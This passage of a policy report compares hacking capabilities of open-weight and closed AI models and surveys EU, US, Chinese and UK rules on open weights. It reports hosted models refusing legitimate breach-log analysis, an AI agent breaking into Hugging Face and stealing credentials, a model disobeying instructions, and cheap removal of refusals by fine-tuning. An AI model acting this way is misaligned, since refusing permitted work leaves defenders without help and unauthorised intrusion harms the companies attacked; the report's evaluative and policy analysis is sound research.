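AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI based its range of four to seven months on these results together. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

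V4-Pro fits the range less well, because its lag on "The Last Ones" was longer than the headline figure. It did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. The lag doesn't reflect this price difference, though dozens of failed attempts on a real network would give its owners plenty of warning.

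AISI lists several limits. It did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. It regards the network results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about subjects other than hacking.

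The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got a similar answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, which is again a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six. CAISI combines many tests into one scale, on which

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time.

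The measured lag can vary greatly with the choice of test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. A test can't show much of a gap when every strong model scores near the maximum, and a model may have seen public questions during training. Z.ai itself had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on a software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

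### Kimi K3, and what refusals change

In July, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, up to running code of its choice on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

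Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so by a standard statistical calculation its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's overall rating for hacking came from ExploitBench alone.

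The institutes had switched off the filters around the closed models to measure their full ability. Ordinary users can't do this, so the lag understates how much a release can change what criminals can access. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

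CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved writing an exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. These refusal rates apply only to the model as released.

### Newer results

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated its lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

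Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar ability had arrived. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI's four-month estimate is consistent with Anthropic's results.

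The gap is wider on longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. In separate tests, Irregular found GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Tests built from published flaws may therefore overstate how close a model is to the frontier.

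Closed models have since improved again. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the typical cost of a successful run with the newer model at $168. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had automated protection, but nobody was responding to the attack, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

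The estimates of the lag are fairly consistent, given how different the tests were:

| Open-weight model | Kind of task | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined | 4 months | CAISI |
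| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | The Straits Times |

A few months is a bigger gap when progress is fast. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, a model that lags by *L* months can complete tasks only

2^(−*L*/*d*)

times as long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that *d* was 4.7 months for hacking, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. A lag of four months then means tasks about 55% as long, and a lag of seven months means about 36%. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, put both the lag and the doubling time at 5.7 months, which gives exactly half, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's trend by a wide margin,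 so the gap in ability may have widened for a time even as the gap in months narrowed.

### Time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before a comparable model becomes public without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this period by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

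Finding a flaw takes only part of the time, because someone then has to write and test a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. With a lag of five months, a company that waits a month for access and spends two months finding and fixing flaws leaves its customers two months to update. A bank may manage that, but a hospital that can't take its equipment offline may not. A small business without access to the closed model has to rely on its suppliers.

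The lag may also vary between subjects because of how developers train their models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general scores implied, since Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking and Moonshot could not have copied them. This explanation is speculative, and GLM-5.3's progress a month later suggests that blocking such answers will not hold other developers back for long.

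There is much less evidence about the lag in biology. SaferAI's finding of a few months is the closest thing to an estimate. CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions, not how much it knew. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that open-weight models were also behind on simulated intelligence work and weapons development, but were often still capable enough to cause concern.

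Even if the lag were the same in both subjects, it would help defenders less against a biological attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed unusually quickly, but they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Governments could use a few months' warning to stockpile masks or improve disease monitoring, but they could hardly prepare a vaccine for every virus that someone might build.

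### Whether open access helps defenders or attackers more

The companies that signed July's open letter argued that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use, CBS News reports. Hugging Face's experience that month is probably their best evidence.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal networks over a weekend. Investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 entries. They first tried hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, this analysis did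 not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

After the breach at Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It gave the narrower advice that defenders should choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

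The incident is weak evidence of how much open weights help attackers, because the attacking agent ran on OpenAI's own closed models. Hosts can also solve the refusal problem without publishing weights. The Record reports that after the breach, OpenAI let Hugging Face use its models without the restrictive filters, through a programme for trusted organisations. But a small company under attack may not have time to apply for such a programme, and it would still have to send its logs to someone else.

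GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work even though it trailed the best closed models by months. Defenders who need to read logs can therefore often use an older open-weight model, and delaying the newest one's release would affect them little. A delay matters more to people who want to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, because a stronger model will find flaws that a weaker one misses.

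Software defenders have some advantages, since they can test their own source code before anyone else sees it, and a single fix protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw on one machine that nobody has updated. Wide access to capable models is therefore likely to help organisations that fix flaws quickly and hurt those that don't. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but judge that it significantly increases what malicious hackers can do.

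Dario Amodei thinks the balance in biology could be much worse. In a July essay on open weights published by Anthropic, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, as an example. Even if every vaccine researcher had the same model, vaccines would still need clinical trials and factories. Amodei says testing before release should confirm or refute this worry, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good.

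His argument is weakest on how much a model can help an attacker outside the computer. A biological weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, and each of these can slow an attacker down or give the police a chance to notice. AISI's laboratory work suggests that the need for skill is becoming less of a protection. According to Transformer, AISI found that novices with a language model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Materials are easier to control than skill, and companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders regardless of which models are public.

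## How current law treats open-weight models

The European Union has the most detailed rules on open-weight models. It exempts the developers of smaller ones from some paperwork but gives the developers of the most capable ones the same duties as developers of closed models. The United States has reportedly left open-weight models out of its voluntary federal tests, while three states regulate the largest developers whether or not they publish weights. Chinese and British rules deal mainly with services and uses. All of these regimes impose few duties on people who modify a model after its release.

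### Who has duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a chapter on "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce text, speech, images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess doesn't count, however much computation went into it. The te reo Māori speech models and the cassava app mentioned earlier would therefore probably fall outside the rules, and so would the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train.

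The duties fall on the "provider", the company or person that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public website counts as putting the model on the market, and the provider is the uploader, not the website. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers Moonshot and Alibaba as well as Mistral.

A foreign developer can avoid this by clearly prohibiting use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the company becomes the provider and would have to publish a summary of training data it has probably never seen.

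The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, lists the basic duties and the exceptions for open-source models. Those exceptions do not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The table also includes the duty to appoint a representative (Article 54) and the extra safety duties (Article 55).

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
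|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

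EU lawmakers reasoned that a developer who publishes a model's weights, design and instructions for use is already fairly transparent. They kept the last two basic duties because an open release may reveal little about the training data, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Mozilla's survey of prominent releases supports this point.

But the summaries are mainly for copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work, so they may not show what dangerous material the developer filtered out. The exemption also lets smaller open-source developers skip recording their test results for regulators. Outsiders can test the weights themselves, but only after the weights are available for anyone to download.

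### Which licences qualify

A model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. A research-only licence would not meet this condition, nor would one that requires large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models would not qualify. The developer may sell optional support, but can't offer the model free to universities and charge businesses for it.

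The Commission still allows some safety measures. A developer may check users' identities before they download a model, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country. The developer may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. GLM-5.3's licence is hard to judge under these rules because its security review has a safety purpose but applies only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue.

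Neither identity checks nor restrictions on use give the developer much control. To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let people who pass an identity check share the weights with people who haven't. Lin and colleagues also found that people often ignore restrictions on use. The Commission is right not to penalise developers for taking these precautions, but regulators shouldn't rely on the precautions to work.

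### The line at 10²⁵ operations

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

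Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI used about 2.1 million H100-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that comes to

(2.1 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

or less than a third of the amount that triggers the presumption. This leaves out any computation used to generate artificial training data, which the Commission would count, so the true total may be higher. Even so, the model that received the most thorough published tampering tests may have been one for which the EU would not automatically have required any.

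Developers who make a model safer before release face the reverse problem. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, or deleting a module that contains it, barely changes the amount of computation used in training. The developer could tell the Commission that its model doesn't pose the usual risks, but removing one subject may not be enough if the model is highly capable in others, such as hacking. The Act gives developers no automatic relief for removing knowledge that others would find hard to restore.

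Designation can deal with a small but dangerous model if the Commission notices it early enough. After an open-weight release, designation can improve only later versions and the copies that companies host.

### What the code of practice asks

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fits the evidence on open weights better than the Act does. A developer that signs agrees to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin, partly because tests may underestimate the model and people may get around its safeguards.

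The code also requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. The developer must take into account how it plans to distribute the model. Open-weight models will find this standard hard to meet, since none of the defences in TamperBench reliably withstood deliberate tampering. If a model holds dangerous knowledge, refusal training alone could hardly be enough. The developer would have to remove the knowledge, show that even a modified version would not be dangerous enough to matter, or keep the weights private.

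Samwald and colleagues' examples of safeguards include data filtering, delaying the release of weights, and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, although a developer can't monitor private copies. The code doesn't rank these measures or set how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard should survive. The developer therefore makes the first judgement, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, decides whether to accept that judgement.

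Several of the testing requirements suit open weights. By the time it releases a model, a developer must normally give the AI Office a report that compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. The developer must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. Casper and colleagues found in 2025 that few developers of open-weight models had published tests of this kind.

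After release, the code depends more on what a developer can see. A developer might search code-sharing websites, criminal forums and known malware for signs of its model. From the time it learns that the model contributed to an incident, it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer that cannot see private copies may find out very late or never, without breaking any rule.

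The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. The code by Samwald and colleagues also exempts any closed model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk to security, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. Each stronger open-weight release therefore reduces the number of closed models that developers must protect under the code.

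*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties, but it must show the AI Office how else it meets them and can expect more questions.

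### Modifiers and the one-third guideline

The Act is less clear about people who modify someone else's model. The Commission did not want every fine-tuned model to have a new provider, so it decided that a modifier takes on a provider's duties only after significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guideline, it considers a change significant if the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

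The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a bigger model. The formula used earlier makes this plain. If the original developer trained *N* weights on *D* tokens and the modifier trains the same weights on *D*′ tokens,

share of original compute ≈ (6 × *N* × *D*′) / (6 × *N* × *D*) = *D*′/*D*

so the size of the model cancels out. To cross the threshold on a model from *Deep Ignorance*, which learned from 550 billion tokens, a modifier would need about 183 billion tokens. The hostile fine-tuning in that experiment used 305 million, about 600 times less.

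| Modification | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|
| Removing the refusals from Llama 3.3, assuming ten minutes on an H100 | Less than 0.00001% |
| One full hostile fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* | About 0.05% |
| Forty such runs | About 2% |
| Spending $1 million on computing to retrain the larger gpt-oss model | About 16% |
| The Commission's threshold | 33% |

The Llama figure assumes that Meta trained the model's 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. That figure is probably too high, because the Financial Times used no specialist hardware. The gpt-oss figure uses the rental price of $3 per hour given earlier. At that price, an attacker with $1 million, the smallest budget OpenAI had in mind for its tests, would use only about half the computation needed to become a provider. Some changes, such as merging two existing models, may involve no training.

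If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly $7 million of rented computing.

The Commission gives three reasons for setting the threshold so high, and two of them are sound. A modifier who uses a lot of computation has probably changed the model enough for regulators and customers to need new documentation, and has probably also used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. The third reason is that the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That may well be true, but a very small modification can change the risk too.

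There is a reasonable defence of the guideline that the original developer remains responsible for small modifications. Developers who publish weights should expect someone to remove the refusals within days, and the code calls for safeguards that account for such attacks. The guideline also places the duty on a company that has money, staff and a chance to act before release. It works less well when a modifier adds material the developer left out, such as the viral sequences missing from Evo 2, or material the developer could never have filtered out in advance, such as the faces of particular victims.

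Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A threshold of 0.05% could affect many of the more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, most of which probably do harmless things such as answering questions about a company's products. A harmless fine-tune can take as much computation as a hostile one, so no threshold based on computation will separate them. The Act's definition of putting a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified model for no reward may not be a provider at any threshold. Someone who intends to make a dangerous model is also unlikely to submit the required documents to the Commission.

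The one-third figure is a guideline, not part of the Act. The Commission could in principle conclude that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, though its FAQ describes only modifications above one-third as making someone a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and says it may change its approach. For now, the guideline is a good way to spare ordinary fine-tuners from rules meant for large developers, but a poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous.

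A newer rule does not depend on computation. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices. The ban targets the best-documented harm from modified open models and lets regulators act against businesses that offer such systems. It will do little about offenders working offline, because the police would have to find them first.

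The Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Commercial services can comply, but common modifications to open-weight models can make the marks that developers train into them undetectable. The duty is therefore much more useful for labelling honest companies' content than for tracing criminal activity.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, require changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gives DeepSeek's R1 two extra years, but not gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cut-off.

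The AI Office used these powers within the month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of questions. One group asked about safety, security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests, but the Commission has not named them. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

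Open-weight developers will find the question about monitoring the hardest to answer because they can't see private copies. A regulator that expected a complete account of how people use a model would in effect be asking companies not to publish weights.

The AI Office has limited capacity to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each of the 37 open-weight model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed, not counting closed models.

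Open weights make models easier for governments to test. The Commission's research centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and did not have to negotiate special access with their developers, as LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports, citing Politico. The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing several as well. Government researchers can also modify their copies to see what an attacker might get from them, which they could not do with a closed model unless the company helped.

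If a model does badly on a test, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. For a hosted model, any of these could end access in Europe. The provider of an open-weight model could delete its official copy and stop hosting the model, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and fining it for those copies would punish it for something it couldn't prevent. The recall power is useful mainly as a threat before release or as a way to stop European companies from building on the model.

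### From monitoring to exemption in the United States

US federal policy on open weights began in October 2023, when President Biden ordered a review of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare that evidence with agreed warning signs, and prepare to act if those signs appeared.

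This was a sensible response to the evidence available in 2024. But monitoring can warn only about the next model, although open models' lag behind closed ones gives the government perhaps four to seven months' notice, judging by the estimates of that lag in hacking ability. NTIA's approach therefore depends on the government being able to decide within a few months of a bad result. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year his administration adopted a policy of encouraging American open-weight models.

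On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the programme will not include open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times), which also relies on unnamed sources, reports that officials told leading AI companies about the exemption at the White House on 4 August. The framework was not public when either report was published, so its exact scope was unclear.

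The order does address open-source AI to some extent. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told reporters in July that it "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction", Semafor reports, and a White House official hinted at further action on Chinese open models. Scanning might find flaws in published software or models, but it is not a review before release.

The evidence on control makes it hard to justify exempting open-weight models, because a missed test matters most when the developer can't fix or withdraw the model afterwards. The exemption also gives American companies an odd incentive to publish their models' weights, since doing so would let them avoid the review.

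Practical reasons support the decision. A voluntary American programme could not compel Chinese companies to take part, and reviewing only American open-weight models might slow them down while their competitors carried on. Cairncross argues that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Dario Amodei, by contrast, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, which would also bind his company's competitors.

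The government still tests open-weight models outside the programme, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and defenders can learn from the results what to prepare for. But the voluntary programme would not have required Moonshot to delay releasing Kimi K3 if the results had been worse.

Congress has been more concerned with competition. A bill that advanced in September would promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Switching to American models could reduce people's dependence on Chinese suppliers, but people can easily remove the refusals from American models such as Gemma and Llama too.

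### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each model, and those of any size must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

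SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as a release, so the developer has to publish the same information as for a hosted model. The law doesn't require any particular safeguard, so an open-weight developer can comply fully without safeguards that survive tampering. The public still learns what the developer did and didn't test. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model has no duties unless their own training reaches the threshold, so an ordinary modifier is even less likely to be covered than in Europe.

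California's definition of catastrophic risk lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model. A developer can't discount a risk because a competitor's model released the month before provides the same information. This keeps the baseline from rising with every release, which addresses the problem of small increases in risk adding up.

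The thresholds are less well suited to open weights. By the estimate above, training gpt-oss took about a thirtieth of the computation needed to count as a frontier model. The revenue test spares small companies, which helps keep the burden proportionate, but a start-up with little revenue can publish a model as dangerous as a large company's. SB 53 doesn't exempt foreign developers, but California could find it difficult to enforce a penalty against one with no business in the state.

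New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline makes sense for a hosted model, which the developer can fix immediately. The developer of an open-weight model has to hear about the incident from someone else, and the shorter deadline then mainly helps the authorities warn others sooner.

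Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could help verify claims that outsiders can't currently check, such as how thoroughly a developer filtered its data. But an annual audit may come months after the weights are public, so it is more likely to improve the developer's next model than to catch a mistake in the current one.

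### China regulates services more than weights

China, the source of the strongest open-weight models, has no law specifically about them. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. These companies are responsible for what their services produce, and many must register with the authorities. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* notes that most of the rules bind providers, not users. But since September 2025, people who publish AI-generated content online must label it and may not remove existing labels.

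A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on Qwen has its own legal duties, even though Alibaba trained the model. These duties fall on a company that can still monitor and ban users, but they do not cover private copies or services outside China.

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements for services to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that they ought to refuse, and for companies building on someone else's model to use one registered with the government. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Testing refusals is a reasonable check on a service whose operator controls the model, but the score is almost no guide to how the same weights will behave after someone modifies them.

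Chinese officials have recognised this problem in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, non-binding guidance from September 2025. It warns that flaws in open-source models can spread to everything built on them, and that criminals can use such models to train malicious ones. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Standards that cover training and release would apply while Chinese developers still control their models. The export controls proposed in October could do so too, though their purpose is partly economic.

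### The United Kingdom's voluntary approach

Britain has some of the best evidence on open-weight models but has mostly relied on voluntary measures. The UK AI Security Institute tests models, publishes the results and works with developers by agreement. The government's AI cyber security code, published on 31 January 2025, is also voluntary, as Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) explains. The code covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the training data or extracting a model. Companies that run an open-weight model can use much of this advice, but there is little point in protecting the weights from theft once anyone can download them.

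The main move towards criminal law is a bill the government introduced in February 2025, which would make it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Unlike the EU's one-third guideline, the offence depends on what the tool is designed to do, so it could apply to a person who adapts an open model in an afternoon as well as to a company that trains one from scratch.

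## Matching regulatory duties to what can be controlled

Few duties can affect a model once its weights are public, so the most useful duties are those developers carry out before release. Testing a modified version of the model is the easiest to justify relative to its cost. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model makes sense for some subjects, while a ban on release requires evidence that the danger is catastrophic and that people couldn't get the same help elsewhere. Regulators can compare these options using the principle of proportionality in EU law.

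### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A duty is suitable if it can achieve its aim, necessary if no lighter one would work as well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues apply these conditions to tests of AI models, but the conditions work for other duties too.

To judge suitability, a regulator needs to know whether the people bound by a duty can still carry it out, and whether the safeguard still works after someone modifies the model. Suitability also depends on the aim. Refusal training is suitable for protecting ordinary users from harmful answers, but not for stopping a terrorist who can remove it in minutes.

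Necessity calls for comparisons. Mougan and colleagues picture the options on a graph of effectiveness against burden. A duty with effectiveness *E* and burden *B* is unnecessary if another duty has

*E*′ ≥ *E* and *B*′ < *B*

If deleting a model's virology module protected the public as well as withholding the whole model would, a ban on release would be unnecessary. To know whether it does, a regulator needs results from testing different safeguards against the same attacks, and researchers have only recently begun to produce such results.

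Whether a duty is proportionate depends on how much harm the release would add, how hard it is for an attacker to undo the safeguard, and how much the duty burdens everyone else. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far the developer's constraints result from its own choices. A company that chooses to publish weights gives up the ability to monitor and patch the model, so it can't fairly object when regulators expect more of it before release. But any loss to a hospital that wanted to run the model still counts, because the hospital did not make that choice.

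### Incentives instead of duties

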